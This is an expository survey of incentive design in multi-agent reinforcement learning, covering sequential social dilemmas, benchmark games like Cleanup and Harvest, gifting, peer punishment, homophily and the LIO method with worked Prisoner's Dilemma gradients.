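# Incentive design in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how agents that reward one another can escape sequential social dilemmas

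## Sequential social dilemmas and what an incentive changes in them

Incentive design in multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of added rewards that change how learning agents behave towards one another. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When several such agents share an environment and each learns only from its own reward, they often end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. One family of remedies keeps the learning algorithm the same but changes the rewards, so that either the agents reward one another for cooperating or a central party rewards them.

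The usual model is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. In most of the games below, each agent sees only part of the state. Extrinsic reward comes from the game itself. Incentive reward is what another agent or a designer adds or subtracts to change behaviour. The agent that sends it is the giver, and the agent whose learning it affects is the recipient.

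An agent acts according to a policy $\pi_\theta$, which turns an observation into probabilities over actions. The parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. The policy-gradient method lets the agent play an episode and then updates the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \kappa \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, $\kappa$ is a step size, and $G_t$ is the return, the sum of the agent's rewards from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Actions followed by high returns become more probable. $G_t$ includes only the agent's own rewards, and an incentive works by adding a term to that sum.

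### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a gap of 1

The smallest useful example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the following rewards for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| **Defect** | T = 0 | P = −2 |

Defecting yields 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates and −2 instead of −3 if the other player defects, so it is better by 1 in both cases. Yet social welfare, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards, is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one does and −4 when neither does.

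Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, worked out what a policy-gradient learner does with this matrix. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $\theta_1$ and agent 2 with probability $\theta_2$, and agent 1 pays agent 2 an incentive $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Agent 2's expected reward in a round is then

$$\theta_1\theta_2(-1+\eta_C) + \theta_1(1-\theta_2)\eta_D + (1-\theta_1)\theta_2(-3+\eta_C) + (1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)(-2+\eta_D)$$

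Differentiating with respect to $\theta_2$ gives $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$, which does not depend on agent 1's probability $\theta_1$. Without incentives the derivative is −1, so every update pushes agent 2 towards defection no matter what agent 1 does. Incentives reverse the push if $\eta_C - \eta_D$ exceeds 1, as it does with either a payment of 1.5 for cooperating or a fine of 1.5 for defecting.

The matrix also limits what such an incentive is worth to the giver. When one player switches from defection to cooperation, the other gains 2, again regardless of its own move. Both players therefore benefit if the giver transfers any amount between 1 and 2 out of its own reward in return for the switch. If it gives 1.5, each player gains 0.5.

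### Policies instead of moves

In the matrix, cooperating is a single move. In a Markov game it may take hundreds of steps and some skill. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore attached the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. Their definition takes a two-player Markov game and two disjoint sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. Policies from the two sets play one another, and their long-run payoffs fill in an empirical version of the table above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, those payoffs satisfy four conditions:

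- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the one whom a defector exploits.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The matrix with the gap of 1 meets all four, with greed and fear both present.

The researcher chooses which policies count as cooperation and which as defection. Leibo and colleagues measured a behaviour and set thresholds on it, so policies between the thresholds belong to neither set. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Agents fired often if they had learned where apples were scarce and removals lasted long, and less if they had learned where apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues used the first group as defectors and the second as cooperators. When the resulting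 payoffs formed a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt a prey and earn more by catching it together, also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas. The two games can look identical from their payoffs alone, but when Leibo and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. They attribute the difference to which skill is hard to learn, which is aiming a beam at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting as a pair in Wolfpack. This seems to imply that an incentive payment larger than the gap may still fail if the recipient has never learned how to cooperate.

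For more than two players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one more player would earn by cooperating and by defecting against the number of others who cooperate. As in the two-player case, a social dilemma requires that players earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when they are exploited by defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

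### Why independent learners settle on defection

Independent learners treat one another as part of the environment. An agent's return includes everything it loses by cooperating but not the benefit to others, so the policy gradient gives that benefit no weight.

Social dilemmas are harder to escape when the harm from defecting is delayed. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is the best choice over any sufficiently short horizon but harms the group later. An agent that strips a patch of apples is rewarded at once. The loss comes much later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's behaviour, and the agent has to trace it back to the action that caused it.

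Memory could in principle help, because an agent that remembers its partner's last move can reward cooperation with cooperation. But Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that equilibria of permanent defection still exist when agents have memory. They also show that, even in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players remember one round, learners can converge more robustly to those equilibria than to cooperative ones.

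Experiments support this argument. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine fast-running dilemma environments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same variant of policy gradient to train agents on either their own rewards or one common reward. Selfish learners had a mean return of 39 in Coins, compared with 164 under common reward, 67 compared with 420 in the open version of Harvest, and 0 compared with 970 in Clean Up. Defection is not inevitable. When apples were abundant in Gathering, the agents had little reason to fight and mostly did not.

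Yang and colleagues argue that training all agents centrally on the common reward scales poorly to large populations and that self-interested parties may not adopt it. Hughes and colleagues also identify the lazy-agent problem, in which an agent collects the group's reward while others do the work.

### The test games

Most of the literature relies on four games, though the rules vary more than the shared names suggest.

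The simplest is Escape Room, introduced by Yang and colleagues. Each of N agents can be at the start, at a lever or at a door, which opens only while M agents pull the lever. Staying put gives a reward of 0, and pulling the lever gives −1. Any other move also gives −1 if fewer than M agents are at the lever. An agent that goes to the open door earns 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts five steps. The best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two players and one lever-puller, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three players and two pullers. Ordinary policy-gradient agents finished with negative totals because they either stayed at the start or went to a closed door. Pulling the lever earns 1 less than staying at the start, so here too an incentive must exceed 1 to make pulling worthwhile.

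In Coin, also called Coins or the Coin Game, two players walk around a grid that contains coins in each player's colour. A player receives 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of multi-agent environments, notes that if both players ignore colour, their expected reward is 0. A player who leaves the other's coin alone gives up 1 and spares the other a loss of 2. Setting aside the time spent walking, this is the same trade as in the matrix.

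Cleanup is a public goods game. Agents earn 1 per apple, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and clearing waste earns nothing. In SocialJax the probability that an apple regrows is

$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{d - \theta_d}{\theta_r - \theta_d},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

where $d$ is the polluted fraction of the river, $\alpha$ is the maximum growth rate, $\theta_d$ is the pollution level at which growth stops, and $\theta_r$ is the level at which it fully recovers. On the smaller of the two maps that Yang and colleagues used, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\theta_d$ is 0.6 and $\theta_r$ is 0, so a river with 30 per cent pollution gives half the maximum growth.

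In Harvest, also called Commons Harvest, agents instead cooperate by leaving apples uneaten. An apple regrows faster when more uneaten apples lie nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, an apple regrows with probability 0.005, 0.02 or 0.05 per step when there are one, two or at least three apples within a radius of 2. SocialJax lowers these probabilities to 0.001, 0.005 and 0.025, which makes the commons much easier to deplete. It also offers three layouts: Open has no internal walls, Closed has two rooms with one entrance each, and Partnership has two rooms that each need two agents to defend them.

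Cleanup scores from different papers are hard to compare because the game's settings vary. Hughes and colleagues used five agents and a beam that takes 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's. Yang and colleagues shrank the maps to 7×7 and 10×10, cut episodes to 50 steps and disabled the beam that tags other agents. They also fixed the direction agents face, so that nobody could clean the river from the orchard. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), cleaning itself lowers an agent's reward by 1, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses ten agents.

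SocialJax takes its Coins, Commons Harvest and Clean Up mainly from Melting Pot 2.0, an older evaluation suite, and gives each agent an 11×11 view. It does not include Escape Room. Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for all nine environments. Clean Up showed greed, because apples grow only when at least three agents clean the river, and once three are cleaning, another agent does better in the orchard. The Harvest games showed fear, because agents did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but worse if some did not. If this is right, an incentive in Harvest might only need to get a group cooperating, whereas in Clean Up the temptation to free-ride lasts as long as the others keep cleaning. Guo and colleagues also report fear without greed in Coins. This is a little surprising, because agents earn a point for every coin of the wrong colour, and it may reflect how well the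 sampled policies had learned to collect coins.

Newer suites also rely on such diagrams. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) checked its own variant, OpenCleanup, with agents built on the language model GPT-6-Luna. It prompted some agents to care about the whole group and others to act only in their own interest, though the self-interested agents were still allowed to clean. The payoffs again met the conditions.

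### Measuring what a group achieves

Social welfare, or collective return, is the main yardstick. It counts extrinsic rewards only, because an incentive that costs the giver nothing would otherwise inflate the total without a single extra apple. Hughes and colleagues report three further measures. Sustainability is the average time in the episode at which agents collect rewards. Contribution to the public good, in Cleanup, is the number of waste cells that agents clear. Equality derives from the Gini coefficient:

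$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

where $R^i$ is agent $i$'s return. Some researchers add a measure called peace, which tracks how little the agents' policies defect.

Welfare can be high while equality is low. At the optimum of two-player Escape Room, one agent receives 10, while the agent at the lever receives −1 and would have been better off doing nothing. Welfare is at its maximum of 9, but equality is only about 0.39. A transfer of 5.5 from the first agent to the second would leave each with 4.5, making their rewards equal without changing welfare.

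### Inequity aversion, the older remedy

Before agents paid one another, researchers tried changing what each agent counts as its own reward. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's extrinsic reward, and $B_i$ and $A_i$ are how far it is behind and ahead of the other agents, averaged over all of them. An agent with less than $i$ counts as zero in $B_i$, and an agent with more counts as zero in $A_i$. The $\alpha_i$ term penalises an agent for having less than others, a crude model of envy, and the $\beta_i$ term penalises it for having more, a crude model of guilt. Since rewards in a Markov game arrive at different times, the comparison uses a decaying running total of each agent's rewards.

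In the matrix, defecting against a cooperator puts a player 3 ahead, so guilt lowers its utility from 0 to $-3\beta$, and cooperating becomes the better reply once $\beta$ exceeds 1/3. But a player who cooperates against a defector is 3 behind, so envy increases the advantage of defecting from 1 to $1 + 3\alpha$. Guilt can therefore remove the greed but not the fear, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

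The experimental results were similar. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents reached a high collective return, with two of them cleaning consistently. But guilt had to be common in the population, and Hughes and colleagues describe such agents as "quite exploitable". Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines.

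The method also assumes that a difference in reward indicates a difference in behavior. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, consider the same Prisoner's Dilemma as above, except that one player's own reward is lower by 5 in every outcome. When both cooperate, the rewards are −1 and −6. If the disadvantaged player defects, they become −3 and −5. This narrows the difference from 5 to 2, so an envious player now has an added reason to defect. Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's reward with the range of rewards possible for that agent instead. Even with this change, someone has to build the preference into every agent beforehand, which is hard when the agents belong to different owners.

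### Where the payment schemes part ways

An incentive reward, by contrast, comes from outside the recipient, which can remain entirely selfish. In peer incentivization, agents reward or penalise one another without a central authority, while in other schemes a designer outside the game sets the incentives for all agents. Groups of more than two peers face a second-order dilemma. In Cleanup, every agent that eats apples gains when an agent gives up some of its own reward to incentivize the cleaner, but each would rather another agent did so.

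Schemes also differ in whether giving a reward reduces the giver's own. In a zero-sum transfer, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, so no sensible giver in the matrix game would offer more than 2. If the giver loses nothing, or only a fraction of that amount, this limit no longer applies, and a scheme may succeed by using reward that no agent gave up.

The gap of 1 can be read from the matrix, but in Cleanup the corresponding figure is unknown and changes with the state of the river and the other agents' behaviour. Some schemes set the reward amount by a rule fixed in advance, while others train an incentive function, usually a neural network that maps what the giver observes to the rewards it sends. Yang and colleagues argue that adding a "give reward" action to an ordinary learner is not enough, because a gift typically benefits the giver only episodes later, after the recipient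 has learned from it.

Finally, the recipient may or may not be able to refuse an incentive. Yang and colleagues assume that it cannot. This assumption hardly matters for the payment of 1.5 in the matrix, since a selfish agent would accept it anyway. The fine of 1.5 closes the same gap, but a selfish agent that could refuse it would do so, unless the other player agreed to the same fine.

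## Gifts as ordinary actions

The simplest way to let agents reward one another is to give each agent an extra action that sends reward to another agent. Agents choose this action just as they choose to move or turn, and they learn when it benefits them through their ordinary learning algorithm. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced the idea and compared three rules for where the gifted reward comes from.

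- Under zero-sum gifting, a gift of value $g$ lowers the giver's own reward by $g$. An agent may give as often as it likes.
- Under a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with an allowance that it can only give away. Giving uses up the allowance but costs the agent no reward.
- Under a replenishable budget, the allowance starts at zero and grows as the agent collects extrinsic reward.

Both budget rules add reward that no agent gave up. All three rules fix the size of the gift, but later schemes let agents learn what fraction of their reward to give, as in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024).

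### Why the giver stops giving

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, a payment of 1.5 for cooperating leaves both players better off. Suppose agent 1 has a gift action worth 1.5 and uses it with probability $q$ whenever agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 expects an extra $1.5q$ for cooperating, so its policy gradient is $1.5q - 1$, which favours cooperation when $q$ exceeds 2/3.

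Agent 1's gradient with respect to $q$ is $-1.5\,\theta_2$, where $\theta_2$ is the probability that agent 2 cooperates. The gradient is negative whenever this probability is above zero. The gift comes after agent 2 has moved, so agent 1 gains nothing from it within the episode.

Agent 1 benefits from its gifts later, through their effect on agent 2's learning. If $q$ is 0.8, agent 2's gradient is +0.2, so its next update makes it slightly more cooperative. Each extra percentage point of cooperation then raises agent 1's reward by 0.02 per episode, minus 0.012 for additional gifts. But agent 1 gets this gain in every later episode, whether or not it gives in that episode. When the learning algorithm compares episodes with and without a gift, the reward is still 1.5 lower in those with one. So $q$ falls, and once it drops below 2/3, agent 2 gradually goes back to defecting.

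Yang and colleagues argued against a "give reward" action because of this credit-assignment failure, and their learned incentive functions fix it by calculating how a reward changes the recipient's next update. A gift could also benefit the giver within a single episode if the game had several rounds and the recipient had already learned to cooperate only after receiving a gift. An agent would have to give at a loss until the recipient had learned this.

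### Ten agents in Harvest

Lupu and Precup tested the three rules in Harvest with ten agents that used deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. An agent could fire a tagging beam, which removed its target for 25 steps, or a gifting beam of the same range, which split a reward of 1 among the agents it hit. The fixed budget was 40, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected.

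Agents without gifts became greedier as they learned to gather. Between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, they stripped the orchard early and earned little. They recovered by tagging one another, which cut the number of active gatherers to what the apples could support. Performance fell as far and for as long under both budget rules as it did without gifts. Zero-sum agents had only a small dip and reached their final performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. But all the groups ended at about the same level, and gifting rates fell towards zero under every rule.

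Much of the improvement may come from the penalty for giving rather than from the gift. Deep Q-learning agents explore by acting at random, especially early on, so they sometimes give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, they lose 1 point of reward when they do this with anyone in range. Lupu and Precup suggest that these agents learned to tag whoever stood in front of them partly to avoid the loss, and so could already tag accurately when the orchard needed fewer gatherers. During most of the period when the others were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, yet kept more of their rivals out of play.

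There is also some evidence that gifts encouraged restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and re-tested agents saved at different stages of training, zero-sum agents from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 gathered more sustainably than the rest. By the end of training they were as greedy as the others. The comparison did not include agents that incurred the penalty without delivering a gift, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

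### Games with two equilibria

Gifts have a clearer effect in coordination games, where cooperation is already stable once agents reach it. In the Stag Hunt, two players choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging alone. The rewards for the row player are:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2 | r |
| **Forage** | 1 | 1 |

Here $r$ is negative, because hunting alone is dangerous. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt or for both to forage, since neither gains by switching alone. Hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts with probability above $(1-r)/(2-r)$, which is 3/4 when $r$ is −2 and 7/8 when $r$ is −6. Learners that start below this threshold usually end up foraging.

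Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, added zero-sum gifts to such games. With $N$ players and gifts $g_1, \dots, g_N$, player $i$'s reward changes by

$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

They prove that gifts leave the pure-strategy equilibria of any one-shot game unchanged. Whatever the others do, player $i$ gains $g_i$ by making the same move without the gift, so no equilibrium includes giving. Gifts can only affect which existing equilibrium the learners reach.

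Wang and colleagues treated learning as a dynamical system. Each player has four actions (hunt or forage, with or without a gift) and four parameters that determine the probabilities of those actions. Both players follow the exact gradient of their own expected reward, so the eight parameters trace a path that depends only on where they start. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the path leads to it. With $r = -6$ and a gift of 10, the basin of mutual hunting was larger than without gifts, and larger gifts enlarged it further.

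Wang and colleagues explain this as one player reducing the other's risk. Their equations seem to imply something different. A received gift adds the same expected amount whether the recipient hunts or forages, so it cancels out of the recipient's gradient. What remains is the cost of the player's own gifts. Let $x_H$ and $x_F$ be the parameters for hunting and foraging without a gift, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_F$ the probabilities of those two actions. Their difference then changes at the rate

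$$\dot x_H - \dot x_F = (\pi_H P_F + \pi_F P_H)(Q_H - Q_F) + g\,G\,(\pi_H - \pi_F)$$

where $P_H$ and $P_F$ are the total probabilities of hunting and foraging, $Q_H$ and $Q_F$ are their expected rewards before gifts, and $G$ is the probability of giving. The first term is the ordinary pull towards whichever move earns more. The second appears because, as the player learns to stop giving, it shifts towards the gift-free action that it already prefers.

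Suppose both players hunt with probability 0.5, forage with probability 0.2, hunt and give with probability 0.2, and forage and give with probability 0.1. The other player hunts with a total probability of 0.7, which is below the threshold of 7/8. The first term is therefore −0.41, but the second is +0.9, so the first update favours hunting.

Wang and colleagues also trained deep Q-learning agents, which had to estimate the rewards from experience. They report the percentage of 1,024 runs that reached the better equilibrium:

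| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, r = −2 | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Stag Hunt, r = −6 | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Stag Hunt, r = −10 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Three players, r = −6 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Four players, r = −6 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Ten repeated rounds, r = −6 | 0.0 | 19.7 |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone was most dangerous. When the danger was lowest, they slightly hurt results, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts worth five times the reward for a successful hunt, nearly four in five two-player runs failed to reach the better equilibrium.

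None of this applies to a true Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium and so there is no cooperative basin for gifts to enlarge. Cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting, so the first term of the equation is always negative. The second term can outweigh it for a while if the players start out mostly cooperative, but it shrinks as they stop giving.

### When each agent would rather another paid

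Larger groups also face the second-order dilemma. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) isolates it in a one-step game with ten players. A contributor gives up 1 to add 3 to a public good that all participants share equally. A defector shares in the good without contributing, and a nonparticipant takes a safe reward of 1. If all ten contribute, each earns 2, but each gets back only 0.3 of the 3 it added. When Dong and colleagues trained policy-gradient agents on this game, the agents shifted from cooperation to defection, then to nonparticipation, and the level of cooperation kept oscillating.

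They then added punishers, who contribute and also pay $k = 0.35$ to fine a defector 2. If $\theta^{j,D}$ is agent $j$'s probability of defecting, agent $i$'s gradient towards punishing minus its gradient towards merely contributing is

$$-k \sum_{j \neq i} \theta^{j,D}$$

With three defectors expected among the others, this is −1.05. Everyone benefits if the fines deter defection, but contributors who don't punish get that benefit without the loss that comes from punishing. Contributors therefore replace punishers, defectors replace contributors, and no starting point led to lasting cooperation.

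One remedy is to let punishers also fine contributors who do not punish. This created a region of starting points from which cooperation lasted, and one of the three plotted runs reached it. But agents in a longer game would also have to learn this extra layer of enforcement, which may create its own dilemma.

Dong and colleagues instead propose homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. In their version, agents that behave alike in the environment should also incentivize others in the same way. Punishers contribute just as contributors do, so in the one-step game members of the smaller group switch to the larger with probability 0.2. This restored the stable region, which was larger than with the extra fines and persisted when the game's parameters were changed by 20 per cent. The same rule converts punishers when they are the minority, so a group still needs enough of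 them at the start.

For sequential games, each agent learns one value function for its ordinary actions and another for rewarding, fining or ignoring each other agent. An incentive of 1 costs the giver 0.1, which makes giving much cheaper than under zero-sum gifting. A clustering algorithm groups agents by what they do to the shared resource, such as how much waste they clear. Agent $i$ then minimises an added loss:

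$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{homo}} = \sum_{j \in S(i)} \; \sum_{k \neq i,j} \text{CE}\left(a_{j \to k},\; p_{i \to k}\right)$$

$S(i)$ is the set of agents in the same group as $i$, $a_{j \to k}$ is the incentive that $j$ gave $k$, and $p_{i \to k}$ is the distribution over incentives that $i$ would give $k$. The cross-entropy CE is small when $i$ would probably have given $k$ the same incentive as $j$ did. An apple-eater that rewards no one is therefore encouraged to imitate the other apple-eaters if they reward the cleaners.

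Dong and colleagues compared their homophily method with inequity aversion, Yang and colleagues' learned incentives and two other baselines, using five random seeds each. In Cleanup with three agents, the learned incentives produced cooperation within 2 million steps, but were less effective in larger groups. Homophily produced stable cooperation with up to ten agents in Cleanup and with ten in Harvest, typically after about 5 million steps. In a five-agent Cleanup run, a few agents first began to reward cleaners while the others free-rode, and from 2 to 3.3 million steps the group's return oscillated. By 3.9 million steps, three agents were eating apples and rewarding the two that cleaned.

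Removing the homophily loss reduced performance sharply, and with five or ten agents in Cleanup, the method then did worse than every baseline. The value function for incentives excludes those an agent receives from its peers. When Dong and colleagues included them, the agents learned to exchange rewards constantly, regardless of what anyone was doing.

As with inequity aversion, someone has to build homophily into every agent, and an owner who wanted its agent to free-ride could leave out the homophily loss. The method also requires agents to observe the rewards their peers give one another, which Lupu and Precup's Harvest agents could not see.

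### When paying raises welfare

Rewards and fines can sustain the same level of cooperation at very different costs. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies both in an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma, where successful strategies spread through a population and individual agents do not update a policy. The population can contain plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate and also give up $\epsilon$ of their own payoff, punishers to take $\delta$ from a defector and rewarders to give $\delta$ to a cooperator.

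Unlike collective return, their measure of welfare includes these rewards and fines. Each reward directly adds $\delta - \epsilon$, so it raises welfare if the recipient gains more than the giver gives up. A zero-sum gift directly adds nothing. Each fine directly removes $\delta + \epsilon$, because the punisher and the defector both lose reward and nobody gains any.

A fine can therefore raise welfare only by changing behaviour. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues simulated, two cooperators earn 3 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Turning that defector into a cooperator adds 1 to the pair's total per round. A fine of 3 that costs 0.6 to impose removes 3.6, so the pair needs four rounds of cooperation to recover the loss, and never recovers it if the defector doesn't change.

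The second-order dilemma also affects rewarders and punishers differently. If $y$ is the share of defectors, then in a well-mixed population

$$\Pi_{\text{punisher}} = \Pi_C - \epsilon y, \qquad \Pi_{\text{rewarder}} = \Pi_C - \epsilon(1-y)$$

where $\Pi_C$ is a plain cooperator's expected payoff. When one in ten players defects, a punisher falls behind by $0.1\epsilon$ and a rewarder by $0.9\epsilon$. Fines become cheap once they work, while rewards become expensive. This fits the overall finding of Nguyen and colleagues that peer punishment promoted cooperation most strongly but peer reward did more for welfare.

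They also added an institution that could pay or fine chosen strategies, and simulated a grid of 10,000 players who imitated successful neighbours. Paying punishers and rewarders improved both cooperation and welfare. Paying plain cooperators did little, probably because they free-ride on the punishers. Fines worked consistently only against defectors, and fining punishers or rewarders reduced both cooperation and welfare.

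The peer incentives also had to change the recipient's reward by much more than they took from the giver. With $\epsilon$ at 0.6, cooperation fell almost to zero under every reward policy when $\delta$ was 0.4 or 1, but survived under some of them when $\delta$ was 3. The ratio of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$ is one in a zero-sum gift, well below the five at which some cooperation survived.

### Gifts that the recipient cannot see

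To reward generosity, an agent must also be able to identify who was generous. Lupu and Precup made their agents indistinguishable, so a recipient could not repay its giver or refuse to help a cheat. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) study a harder case, in which the recipient cannot detect the gift at all.

In their game, the Manitokan task, two agents on a small grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns an individual reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger collective reward if both doors open. To earn the collective reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and one that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already held it. The gift is an object instead of a reward. Dropping the key after use does not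 reduce the agent's reward, so there is no dilemma, and any failure comes from learning alone.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including several designed for cooperative teams. All nine earned the collective reward less often than agents acting at random. Some learned to open their own door and then kept the key, and others stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

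Showing each agent its own previous action helped only plain policy-gradient agents. With this information and a memory, an agent could connect the collective reward to having dropped the key earlier. Success still varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation with a "self-correction" term, which adds a second gradient based on the collective reward alone and divides it by the log-probability of the agent's own final action. Their derivation used the other agent's policy, but they replaced it with the agent's own, arguing that both agents have the same optimal policy.

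They also compared self-correction with LOLA, a form of opponent shaping in which an agent chooses its behaviour to influence how others learn. LOLA reached a similar median success rate but was less stable, and it needs access to the other agent's policy. Self-correction instead requires the agent to know which part of its reward is collective. This is easy in this task but may not be in Cleanup, where an apple looks the same no matter which agent made it grow.

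Finally, Malenfant and Richards rewarded the gift directly. A bonus for dropping the key after opening one's door made the policy-gradient agents succeed sooner. When the researchers instead penalised agents for every step they held the key after opening the door, the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

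## Learning to Incentivize Others: an agent that learns what to pay

A gift action fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the giver loses reward immediately but benefits only after the recipient has learned from the gift. In 2020, Yang and colleagues built an agent that calculates this later benefit directly. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), works out how a slightly different incentive would have changed the recipient's latest policy update, and how that change would have affected the giver's own extrinsic reward. The giver then adjusts its incentives to increase that reward. Researchers still use LIO as a baseline for newer schemes.

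Each LIO agent has two parts that learn separately. Its policy chooses moves in the game, as in any policy-gradient agent. Its incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the moves the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a reward between 0 and a cap for each of those agents. Yang and colleagues set the cap to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, so that a reward could outweigh what the recipient gives up by cooperating. Choosing the cap therefore requires a rough estimate of that loss. An agent can give and receive rewards but cannot reward itself.

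### Learning from a second episode

Training alternates between episodes from which recipients learn and episodes from which givers learn. In the recipients' episode, agent $j$ receives at each step the total reward

$$r^j_t = r^{j,\text{ext}}_t + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)$$

Here $r^{j,\text{ext}}_t$ is its extrinsic reward, $\eta^i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function, $o^i_t$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $a^{-i}_t$ is the set of moves by everyone except agent $i$. Agent $j$ then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update with step size $\kappa$:

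$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \kappa \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\, G^j_t$$

The return $G^j_t$ includes the payments, so the new parameters $\hat\theta^j$ depend on what the givers paid.

Next, all agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies. This episode shows giver $i$ how much extrinsic reward it earns now that the others have learned from its payments. Call that return $J^i$. The giver needs to know how $J^i$ would have differed if it had paid slightly more or less, and the chain rule gives the answer:

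$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$$

The factor $\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j$ measures how a change in agent $i$'s payments would have changed agent $j$'s update. It follows from the update rule, because the payments enter only through the return:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j = \kappa \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t) \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} G^j_t\right)^{\!\top}$$

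The factor $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$ measures how a change in agent $j$'s policy would affect agent $i$'s return. Agent $i$ estimates it from the fresh episode with a policy gradient that weights agent $j$'s actions by agent $i$'s extrinsic return. If agent $i$ tends to do well after agent $j$ cleans the river, the estimate favours more cleaning by agent $j$. Standard automatic differentiation software handles the multiplication, provided it keeps agent $j$'s update in the computation.

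In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting, agent 2's update adds $\kappa(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$ to its probability of cooperating, where $\kappa$ is the step size. Raising $\eta_C$ by 1 raises that probability by $\kappa$, and agent 1 gains 2 whenever agent 2 switches to cooperating, so the gradient with respect to $\eta_C$ is $2\kappa$. With a step size of 0.001, the gradient is only 0.002, but it is positive, whereas the gradient for an ordinary gift action was negative.

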